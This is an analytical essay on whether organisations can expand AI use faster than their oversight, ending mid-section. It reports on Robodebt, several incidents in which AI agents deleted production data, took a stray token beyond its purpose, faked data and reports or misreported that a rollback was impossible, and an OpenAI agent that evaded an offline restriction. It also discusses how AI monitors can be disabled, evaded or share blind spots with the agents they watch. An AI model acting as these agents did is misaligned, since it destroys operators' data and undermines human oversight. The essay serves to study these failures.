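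Even when a company has to use a technology to learn about its harms, it may not need to use it much. Gans assumed that the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to the scale of adoption, so that using a technology in a tenth of cases gives a 10% chance of discovery. That is roughly true for very rare failures. If one task in a million goes wrong, 1,000 tasks have a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem and a million have a 63% chance. But if one task in 100 goes wrong, 1,000 tasks are almost certain to reveal it, and expanding to a million only multiplies the damage. Gans's argument for rapid, widespread use is therefore strongest for rare failures, where a mistake may also be hardest to reverse. His own proposal, in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, was more cautious. He recommended more small-scale experiments that could identify harms while people can still limit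 the damage.

Both models describe what is best for society, which may differ from what is best for the company running the pilot. Acemoglu and Lensman found that firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the harm. A company may consider its pilot successful because it lost no money, even if its agent did considerable harm to other people. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough, while letting other industries adopt it freely. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it. The regulator, and not only the people who profit from expansion, would then judge whether the pilot had succeeded.

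## What happened in rollouts that grew faster than their controls

Supporters of early deployment expect organisations to catch failures while they are small. Several rollouts have tested this expectation, including the Australian government's scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, which Australians call Robodebt. The government piloted the scheme in 2015 and launched an automated version nationwide the next year, without properly evaluating the pilot.

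### Robodebt

In Robodebt, the government used software to make many more decisions and removed the people who had been checking them, which makes it a useful case for anyone adding AI agents. The system did not use machine learning, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes a description of it as a rigid "system of business rules".

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was a public inquiry into what went wrong with the scheme. Its overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the Department of Human Services checked for overpayments before the scheme. The department compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. A mismatch only started an inquiry, in which an officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.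 The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment.

The new scheme was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. The department gave the online system a limited release in July 2016 and launched it fully in September. By Christmas it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal. Officers had previously taken a year to review that many cases. The extra cases were also weaker, because officers had already examined the most promising files.

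If someone did not explain a mismatch, the program divided the reported income evenly across the period the employer had given, which could be the whole year. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. The program spreads this over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. If every dollar of income reduces her benefit by 50 cents, the program calculates that she owes $6,500, and it can add a 10% penalty. To disprove this, she may need payslips from five years ago, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months.

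Approval was the first governance function to fail. In late 2014, before the pilots, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the law would have to change. By March the proposal for Cabinet left out the legal risk and said no new law was necessary.

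The department then removed most of the human checking. AIhub (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the main online phase. The expected savings depended on this, because checking 20,000 cases a week would have meant hiring enough officers for about 52 times the old reviewing capacity.

People who received the notices had trouble getting help. The department left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that recipients would have to respond online. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how demand for help forced the department to hire short-term staff who lacked the expertise to deal with it. Leaving out the number may have prevented calls that would have been early evidence that many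 debts were wrong.

The problem was already visible in the pilots, where only about 40% of people replied. At that rate, about 12,000 of the 20,000 people sent notices each week would not reply, and the program would calculate their debts by averaging. Some of the people who did not reply had moved house and never saw the notice.

The failure was therefore visible to lawyers before the launch and to recipients within months of it. The Federal Court still did not rule the scheme unlawful until 2019. The Commission found that the ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and other official checks had done nothing to hinder the scheme. The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, AAP reports. SBS reports that the scheme was linked to several suicides.

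The government of the day hailed Robodebt as a "technological triumph", according to Information Age, but a later government accepted the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia. The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes. A government that wants large savings quickly will still have a motive to remove human checks.

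### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank of Australia also planned to cut staff before it had good evidence that it could do without them, but changed course within about a month. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, replied that calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

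Simple arithmetic should have raised doubts about the cuts, because 2,000 fewer calls a week did not come close to justifying them. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, which is a week's work for nine people. For the bot to replace 45 people on 38-hour weeks, those calls would have had to average 51 minutes each. The bank may have had other reasons to expect less work.

Monitoring lagged because the bank had not established whether its remaining staff could handle the calls. Employees noticed first because they answered the phones, and their union had standing to take the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, reversed the job cuts and admitted that its assessment had not considered everything relevant.

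The known harm was weeks of uncertainty for 45 people and extra work for their colleagues. The bank could correct the mistake easily because it could still offer the same people their old jobs. A year later, it might have had to recruit and train replacements while customers waited.

### Amazon

Amazon's failures were shorter, and the company disputes much of what newspapers reported about them. It has been giving its engineers AI coding assistants while cutting corporate staff. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts about 14,000 job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026.

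In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let an AI agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent deleted the environment it was working on in order to rebuild it. A tool that shows customers their cloud spending was down for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper's first report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, relied on four people familiar with the matter.

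Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, normally needs two people to sign off its changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026). That requirement did not apply in this case. The agent had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected because of a human error.

Amazon attributed the incident to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers contacted it about the problem. In its account, Amazon did not say who noticed the deletion or how quickly. Afterwards, it required peer review for access to live systems and added other safeguards.

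The two explanations are compatible. The role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro did. An engineer with the same role could have done so too, as Amazon says, but few would delete a live system to fix a problem in it. Companies rely on employees' caution to limit how they use their permissions, and an agent given the same permissions may not be as cautious.

Three months later, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, according to Roytburg. In the longest, customers could not check out, see prices or reach their account details for about six hours. A briefing note for an engineering meeting, seen by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault had wide effects. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".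 According to Roytburg, the newspaper also saw a later version with the reference to AI-assisted changes removed.

Amazon rejected much of this. It said the outages were unrelated to one another, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon mainly blamed its own systems, which had allowed one team's error to spread further than it should have.

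Even Amazon's version describes a weakness in its controls, because the person who made the change did not catch the bad advice. An engineer reading the wiki directly could also have been misled, but would have had a better chance of noticing the old page's date. The larger failure was that a single mistake could affect so many customers, which would have been dangerous whoever made it.

Accounts also differ on what Amazon changed next. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon said it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, citing internal documents that Business Insider had reported, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems that required engineers to get two reviews and document their changes before release. Amazon's statement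 and NDTV's account could both be true if the reset covered all changes, with or without AI.

With a broader rule, nobody has to decide whether AI helped with a change, but reviews take up more of the reviewers' time. Amazon engineers had told the Financial Times that job cuts left their teams with more urgent incidents each day, which the company disputes. If the engineers are right, Amazon was adding reviews after reducing the number of people who could do them.

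### Two deleted databases

The next two cases involved much smaller organisations. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent 12 days building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. The agent had access to a production database, which holds the live data an application runs on. It deleted the data during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything.

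Lemkin noticed the loss himself. He also complained that the agent had hidden bugs by creating fake data and fake reports, according to NDTV. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the database. Fortune (2025) reports that this was wrong and that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that described rollback as covering database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover. A company that relies on a faulty agent to diagnose the agent's own errors may prolong an incident.

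Replit did not dispute the story. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible" and offered Lemkin a refund. Within days of Lemkin's complaint, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also improved its rollback system and worked on a mode that would let the agent plan changes without making them.

Nine months later, a different agent crossed the same boundary at another company. PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, writes that a coding agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

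The deletion took nine seconds, but several weaknesses had to line up first:

1. The agent's login details did not match, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
2. It searched for a way to do so and found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file.
3. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token could do anything on Railway, the company that hosted its data.
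4. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation before deleting a live volume.
5. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they disappeared with it.

PocketOS had told the agent not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them. When Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. He calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The list does show that the rules were in the agent's instructions and failed to stop it.

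Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup, and he spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote that after more than 30 hours, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, Railway later helped recover data and patched its safeguards.

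Crane's account is detailed, but he has a reason to emphasise the mistakes of Cursor and Railway, because his company had left the token where the agent could find it. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive also said the deletion should not have been possible. Most of the changes Crane wants, such as tokens with narrower permissions and separate backups, would have protected PocketOS just as well against a thief or a tired employee's mistake.

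After its own failure, Replit learned to keep agents in testing away from live data. Its repair did not protect PocketOS, which used other suppliers and whose customers later suffered because the same separation was missing. People who expect organisations to learn from using AI usually mean that each will learn from its own failures. Whether others learn too depends on how much anyone publishes about the cause.

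### What incident counts can show

Five organisations are too few to show how common such failures are. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), two researchers at the security company Cyera, tried to count them in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. They collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, used a series of prompts to an AI model to clean and sort them, then reviewed the results by hand. Of these reports, 344 were relevant to companies and involved damage done by an AI system. In 188 of those 344, an autonomous system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

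The count shows that companies can suffer real damage from their own agents without being attacked, but it is less reliable as a measurement. The study's categories add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither 344 nor 188. Some of its examples are complaints that a single user posted on a website for programmers. The study also describes two AWS outages caused by AI tools, although Amazon says the second did not affect AWS. It says PocketOS permanently lost some data, which appears to conflict with the AI Incident Database's later account. Cyera sells products that protect data and monitor AI agents, so it benefits if companies worry about such incidents.

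Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, and then a sharp rise from December. They connect the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible, but a count cannot show whether agents became more dangerous. If the failure rate stays the same but companies give agents ten times as many tasks and people become twice as likely to report a failure, the number of reports will rise twentyfold.

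Public reports also over-represent dramatic failures. Deletions and destroyed code account for 65 of the 218 categorised incidents, while silent failures, such as invented records that pass as real ones, account for 23. A false record is easier to overlook than a missing database and may sit in a company's files for years. Halamish and Tokarev think leaked secrets and excessive permissions are heavily under-reported, because companies often fix them quietly or consider them insignificant. When such problems repeatedly cause no visible damage, they can come to seem normal, as the eroded seals did at NASA.

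This bias matters most for judging whether organisations catch failures early. Suppose companies have 1,000 agent failures, catch 950 while they are small, and let 50 grow into serious incidents. If half of the serious incidents become public but only one in 1,000 of the small ones does, a database will contain about 25 serious incidents and one small one. A reader could conclude that companies almost never catch failures early, even though these companies caught 95% of them.

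Surveys can include failures that never became public. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and that detection and response could take hours or days. In IBM's survey, by contrast, companies said they contained 83% of their incidents within four hours. This suggests that organisations deal with most of the failures they know about fairly quickly. But the figure excludes failures they never noticed, and a response within four hours can still be too late to prevent damage that takes nine seconds.

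Some of Cyera's cases would have been easy to limit, even without faster detection. One coding agent kept retrying a task and spent $4,200 in three hours because nothing was in place to stop it. Another system made 2.3 million requests to an outside service over a weekend, running up a $47,000 bill. A $500 spending cap would have ended the first incident after about 21 minutes.

### A fast expansion without a known disaster

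The software company that He and colleagues studied more than tripled its pull requests while human review fell. But developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and no serious failure is known.

A bad pull request does no damage until somebody merges it. Developers declined to merge a growing share, and AI review tools examined many of the changes that people did not. Developers could also undo a change after merging it. In the AWS and PocketOS incidents, however, the agents acted directly on live systems, with no second person to check the command and no delay before it took effect.

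The company also had more than a year to adjust, whereas the department took Robodebt from a limited release to a full launch in about two months without fixing known faults. The department also left people outside the organisation to find errors, though they had less information than it did and little power to correct it. Software developers, by contrast, have to work with the code they review and repair, so they have both the means and a reason to complain.

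This comparison is evidence that an organisation can expand AI use quickly without an obvious rise in failures, but not that this one was safe. The study by He and colleagues does not name the company, so outsiders could not connect it with any outage that became public. The study's measures also miss many incidents and slow declines in quality. The company may have been lucky, or its developers may have used separate tools with dangerous permissions that happened not to cause harm.

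### Pace or permissions

A useful way to compare the cases is to ask what would have happened if each organisation had expanded a tenth as fast.

| Case | What allowed the failure | Would a slower rollout have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | An unlawful method, with almost no human checks | Partly: officers could have checked each case, but the method would still have been wrong |
| Commonwealth Bank | Job cuts before good evidence that calls had fallen enough | Probably |
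| Amazon, December 2025 | An agent with an engineer's permissions and no second approval | Probably not |
| Amazon, March 2026 | A mistake that could spread too far | Unclear, because the role of AI and of job cuts is in dispute |
| Replit | An agent in development that could reach live data | Probably not |
| PocketOS | A token with unlimited powers, and backups stored with the original | Probably not |

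The pace of the rollout did the most harm in Robodebt. At the old rate of about 385 files a week, an officer who phoned the woman in the example would soon have learned that she had lost her job. At 20,000 notices a week, the department did not have enough staff to make those calls. A slower launch would also have left time to evaluate the pilots. However, the department went ahead despite the lawyers' warning, so more time might not have helped unless someone with the power to stop the scheme had wanted to know what the evaluation found.

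Lemkin and Crane each lost a database to one agent working on one project, not during an expansion across a large organisation. Their cases weaken the argument that a company can keep harm small by starting small, because the damage depended on what the agent could reach. The same problem arose on a larger scale when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face from a test environment.

Pace still affects how soon such a weakness causes an accident. Suppose one agent task in 100,000 leads an agent to use a token like the one at PocketOS. On average, a company that runs ten tasks a day would have its first accident after about 27 years, and a company that runs 1,000 a day would have one after about 100 days. The slower company has far more time to find and remove the token, but the extra time helps only if someone is looking for it.

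These cases only partly support the idea that organisations catch failures while they are small. Commonwealth Bank did, under pressure from its union. Replit's and PocketOS's users noticed almost at once, but those failures were large from the start. In Robodebt, harm built up over years, which gave the government plenty of time to intervene, but the people who noticed could not stop it. Better monitoring would have helped little in the last three cases. Robodebt needed someone independent with the power to halt it, while Replit and PocketOS needed technical limits that worked before anyone noticed a problem.

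Companies can often set such limits faster than they can hire reviewers, though a small company may depend on its suppliers for them. By Crane's account, Railway did not offer tokens with limited powers, so PocketOS could not have restricted its token. But it could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a recent copy of its data with another company.

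## Can automated monitoring grow as fast as AI use?

Software can enforce a permission limit on any number of agents. If it could also do most of the monitoring, a company would no longer have to hire reviewers in proportion to its AI use, and governance capacity might grow as fast as deployment. Supporters of this idea want AI systems to supervise other AI systems and people to handle only the cases that need human judgement.

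### The case for AI supervisors

The usual design has three layers. Automatic rules block actions the company has defined in advance, such as payments above $10,000. An AI monitor reads everything else the agents do and flags whatever looks wrong. People examine the cases the monitor escalates.

The rules and the monitor scale the same way the agents do. Applying a payment cap to a million payments costs almost no more than applying it to ten. A monitor costs more as the agents do more, but the company can start another copy of it in minutes. If monitoring uses a twentieth as much computing power as the agents do, it will still use a twentieth when the company has 100 times as many agents. A monitor doesn't get tired, and it can check an action in seconds, before it takes effect.

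Anthropic's agents already make more decisions than people could check. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 the company's monitor screened more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents before the agents carried them out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Checking them by hand, at one minute each, would have taken about 95,000 full-time reviewers. Without AI monitoring, a company with that many agents would have almost no monitoring, so the fact that AI monitors make mistakes is not enough reason to reject them.

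Rules work only against actions that somebody thought to forbid. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) add in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that monitors that can block actions generally stop a single action and leave the agent free to look for another way. If a block works against 99% of possible routes and an agent tries 100 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A company should therefore treat a run of blocked attempts as an alarm, even though every block worked.

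### What gets through the layers

Suppose a company's agents attempt 10,000 harmful actions in a year. The rules stop half of them. The monitor covers 96% of the agents' activity and flags 90% of the harmful actions it reads. Human reviewers then recognise 90% of the flagged harmful actions.

| Stage | Harmful actions that reach it | Blocked or passed to the next stage | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
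| Automatic rules | 10,000 | 5,000 blocked | None yet, because the other 5,000 go to the monitor |
| Monitoring coverage | 5,000 | 4,800 covered | 200 |
| AI monitor | 4,800 | 4,320 flagged | 480 |
| Human review | 4,320 | 3,888 confirmed | 432 |

The company misses 1,112 harmful actions, or 11%. The rates for coverage, flagging and human review are each at least 90%, but the company catches only 78% of the harmful actions that the rules let through, because a case has to pass all three steps before anyone acts on it.

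Human review is also the one step that does not grow automatically with AI use. If AI use rises tenfold and the company hires nobody, its reviewers will still confirm about 3,888 cases, and the share of harmful actions it misses will rise from 11% to 46%. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which would take up most of the reviewers' time. A company can add another AI system to sort the flags and discard the weak ones, but that system could also discard a real case.

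### When the monitor and the agent make the same mistake

The example assumes that the monitor is equally good at spotting every kind of harmful action, which is doubtful if the company runs the monitor and the agents on the same AI model. For example, a policy might let agents share "service information" with suppliers. If an agent takes this to include customers' home addresses, the monitor could interpret the policy the same way and approve the transfer.

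Suppose a third of the harmful actions that get past the rules come from mistakes of this kind, and the monitor flags only 10% of those actions but still flags 90% of the rest. The table shows how many of the 10,000 harmful actions the company misses, and how much a second monitor running on the same model would help. Both monitors have the same blind spot for shared mistakes, but their misses are otherwise unrelated.

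| | One monitor | Two monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors share none of the agents' mistakes | 1,112 missed | 723 missed |
| Monitors share a third of the agents' mistakes | 2,264 missed | 2,005 missed |

The shared mistakes double the number of misses. The second monitor cuts the total by 35% without shared mistakes but by only 11% with them, because it then has the same blind spot as the first. A company may buy more copies of a monitor as fast as its AI use grows and still not get much more protection.

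A badly designed seeded-error test would hide this problem. If people invent all the planted faults, the monitor may catch 90% of them but only 10% of the mistakes that it and the agents both tend to make, and the company won't learn this from the test. Some of the planted faults need to be copies of errors the agents have made.

Nobody knows how large the overlap is. Pistillo and colleagues cite warnings from Anthropic, the research institute RAND and the AI-evaluation non-profit METR about shared blind spots, but they offer no measurement. A monitor from a different developer might share fewer mistakes, but it might still share many because developers train their models on similar text.

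Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to a model's judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of dangerous content and the logging that would have alerted reviewers. Anthropic later ran an AI model over every message that people had sent in the affected period, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. At a minute per chat, people would have needed more than 1,200 years of working time to do the same review. The episode is evidence for automated review, but also against relying on layers that a single setting can disable. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* draws a similar lesson from the break-in by the company's agents and calls for prevention, detection and mitigation controls that are independent of one another.

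Agents may even reduce monitoring coverage themselves. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own monitoring can be disabled in simple ways. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic describes these weaknesses only in an unpublished version of its report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how serious the weaknesses are.

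Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. OpenAI's president has said that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective. If it does, running more copies of a monitor that reads this reasoning will not help.

### Monitoring inside the AI laboratories

AI laboratories are the most extreme test of automated monitoring because they have more agents than almost any other organisation, and more money and expertise for monitoring them. Their agents are also unusually capable, so an insurer with simpler agents and narrower permissions may find monitoring easier.

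*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November 2026 report from Apollo Research, collects what the laboratories have disclosed. Apollo has tested AI monitors belonging to Anthropic and OpenAI. It uses "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research, including its review and its major decisions, from people to AI agents. Apollo argues that this could let a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, influence the training of its successors. Some of the report's figures come directly from the companies, and Apollo calculated the others. A transcript or trajectory is the record of one agent's session.

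| Company | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 30,000 agents at work at any one time, August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | About 100,000 transcripts a week flagged for more automated review | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | About 50 of those a week reviewed by people | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total, of which people review 0.00005% to 0.0001% | Inference by Pistillo and colleagues |
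| OpenAI | 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding trajectories escalated for review | Inference by Pistillo and colleagues from OpenAI's account of March 2026 |

Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. The company does not publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimated it from the flag rate. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives that rate as one to two transcripts in every 1,000. If 100,000 flags are 0.1% to 0.2% of all transcripts, the total is 50 to 100 million.

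That total fits poorly with another of Anthropic's figures. Just over a billion decisions in August, spread across 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, comes to only two to five per transcript, which is very few for an agent that does research. The two monitoring systems may count different activity, so the exact percentage deserves little weight, but it would still be tiny if the total were ten times smaller.

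Oversight can be good even when people read only a tiny share of transcripts. If 20 of a million transcripts are harmful, people who read 100,000 at random will see about two of them. But if a monitor ranks all 20 in its top 50, people who read only those 50, or 0.005% of the total, will see every harmful one. With a bad monitor, they could read the same share and see none, so the share alone doesn't show how well a company chooses which transcripts to review.

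The percentage counts only people who look for signs of dangerous behaviour, so it also leaves out other human review, such as engineers checking whether an agent's code works. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the main constraint on Anthropic's output, so people still do a great deal of it.

At 50 cases a week, Anthropic's safety reviewers can confirm at most 50 serious problems. If one in 1,000 of the 100,000 weekly flags were serious, there would be 100 serious problems a week, and reviewers could see at most half of them. Whether a serious problem reaches a reviewer therefore depends almost entirely on the automated stage that reduces the 100,000 flags to 50.

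People also see those cases too late to prevent most harm. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that people almost always review them within a week, and within a few days soon after it deploys a new model. That may be soon enough to notice a pattern that develops slowly across many agents, which is one purpose of this part of the system. It is far too slow to stop a deletion that takes seconds, so Anthropic relies on its other monitor, which screens each action beforehand, to prevent sudden damage.

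Competition gives companies a reason to reduce human review further. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 80 of agents' work and 20 of human review. Agents that are ten times faster cut the total to 28 hours, and review now takes up 71% of it. Pistillo and colleagues write that Anthropic has reported that waiting for human input takes up around 80% of the time in sessions with its model Claude, and they expect companies to respond by handing more decisions to AI agents. A company could accept the wait and let its controls limit its speed, but its competitors would then move ahead.

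### Two incidents at OpenAI

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got round a restriction and reached a public chatbot on the internet. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the timeline.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent receives its first reply from outside | |
| 10:02 | The monitor raises its highest alert | 12 |
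| 10:05 | A person begins to review the alert | 3 |
| 12:34 | Staff end the run by hand | 149 |

It took 164 minutes to stop the run, 149 of them after a person had seen the alert. A monitor twice as fast would have saved six minutes. The software meant to stop the run automatically did not work, and Infobae reports that this left staff confused about whether they needed to end it themselves. The timeline does not show how much of the 149 minutes went to deciding and how much to carrying out the decision. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public documents that staff should either dismiss a flag quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes. If that standard applied in September, staff took about five times as long.

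NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. But detection alone did not end the run, and the agent sent the chatbot 18 more messages after its first test question. The messages did little harm, and OpenAI rated the incident as much less serious than earlier ones.

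OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but the company did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*. Detection took about eight days, compared with 12 minutes in the September incident, so faster monitoring could have helped a great deal in July.

OpenAI said after the July attack that it was putting much more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning so that it could intervene sooner. The quick alert in September suggests this may have helped. But the two incidents are hard to compare, because one involved many agents working together across several systems and the other involved a single agent in one training run. Catching one incident also doesn't show how many others the monitor missed.

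OpenAI fixed the slowest part of its response in July, then found in September that another part had become the slowest. It paused work on its most capable models and later built a system called Control Room to speed up the final step, stopping the model. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research task has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before producing each response. If someone has stopped the task, Control Room denies permission. OpenAI says the model stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

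Those 35 seconds do not include the time staff take to decide. Control Room would have helped little in September if staff had still been unsure whether to act. More importantly, the AI monitor can now order a stop itself. On the September timeline, that would have ended the run in less than 13 minutes, but a false alarm can now also halt useful work. Control Room also blocks all requests if it breaks down, whereas in September the automatic stop failed and the agent kept running. OpenAI had applied this rule to its frontier research first, with the rest to follow. These are the company's own claims, and a surprise drill run by outsiders would test them better.

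### When flags arrive all at once

Pistillo and colleagues worry that a serious incident could overwhelm the people who review flags from automated monitors. In their example, an incident produces 5,000 flags and people review 50 a week. The reviews would take 100 weeks, during which agents that were still running could do more damage.

The company could move other staff to the problem. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge this but say it is unclear whether that would be enough. The figure of fifty reviews a week also counts only the cases Anthropic sends to people, who may be able to handle many more. If each case takes an hour, 125 people could finish 5,000 cases in a 40-hour week. A large laboratory could probably find 125 people, but many of them, like Robodebt's hurriedly hired staff, would lack the expertise.

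The example also combines two stages of Anthropic's system. The company gets about 100,000 flags a week, and its software narrows them to 50 for human review. At the same ratio, another 5,000 flags would add only two or three reviews. A backlog appears only if most of the new flags are serious and the software passes them on. If the software misses them, reviewers will see no surge, which is more dangerous than a long queue.

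In either case, staff should stop the agents before reading the flags. Five thousand flags from one incident probably have a common cause, and reading a few dozen may be enough to identify it. The worst outcome would be if the agents kept running because nobody dared to stop them until every case had been reviewed. A company could avoid this by deciding in advance how many serious flags in an hour will pause a whole group of agents, and by rehearsing the pause.

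### The untested human reviewers

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the human reviewers behind the monitors. Apollo has planted failures of varying severity in real agents' records to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic approval systems would miss. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review or the AI-written summaries used in it, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

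Even a careful reviewer who relies on a summary may dismiss a dangerous session if the summary leaves out the step that made it dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an Anthropic trial in which people chose the option that their AI agent secretly favoured 86% of the time. They do not say how often people would have chosen it without the agent, so the size of the effect is unclear, but the result is a reason to test reviewers with and without AI advice.

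Other industries already run such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fake images of weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays and records how many they spot. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the tester knows. For AI companies, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all agent activity and publishing the share that both the monitors and the people miss. That share would include flaws in activity that the monitors don't cover, which a test of the monitors alone leaves out.

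A company could not tell from a single overall rate which part of the system to repair, so it would also need to test the human stage separately.

| Where testers plant the flaws | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Across all agent activity, including unmonitored systems | The share that the whole system misses |
| In the human reviewers' queue, with the full transcript | How well people judge cases when they have all the evidence |
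| In the same queue, with only the AI-written summary | How many flaws the summaries hide |
| In the queue during a simulated surge | How much accuracy people lose under pressure |

In each test, some flaws should be modelled on the agents' own past mistakes, and others should be made by people or unrelated models. If the monitors caught both kinds equally well, blind spots shared by monitors and agents would look like a minor problem, and there would be a much stronger case for relying on automated monitoring to support rapid growth. If they caught far fewer of the flaws modelled on the agents' mistakes, adding copies of the same monitor would not justify adding agents.

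The reviewers' limited time also restricts testing. Adding five planted flaws a week to Anthropic's 50 weekly cases would increase the workload by 10%. At that rate, it would take 40 weeks to plant 200, enough to estimate the catch rate fairly precisely. People may also be more careful than usual when they suspect a test, and Pistillo and colleagues note that AI models may be too, so the results would probably overstate how well the system works.

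Outsiders would need to see the results to rely on them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, observe that existing data may not show whether people can oversee AI research as it accelerates, because most of it measures what models can do. Independent access alone does not solve this. Pistillo and colleagues call METR's November 2026 report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research the most extensive independent assessment to date, but the public version leaves out most of the decisive evidence. Catch rates should be easier to publish, since a company could release them without revealing which flaws it planted or how an agent might avoid the monitor.

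## Does holding back reduce risk or move it elsewhere?

A company whose reviewers and monitors cannot keep up with its AI systems can expand its use of AI more slowly until they catch up. Critics doubt that this makes anyone safer. They say employees will use AI anyway without telling their employer, less careful competitors will take the lead, and people will lose the benefits of AI while they wait. All three happen, but how much they matter depends largely on what the company holds back.

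### How common shadow AI is

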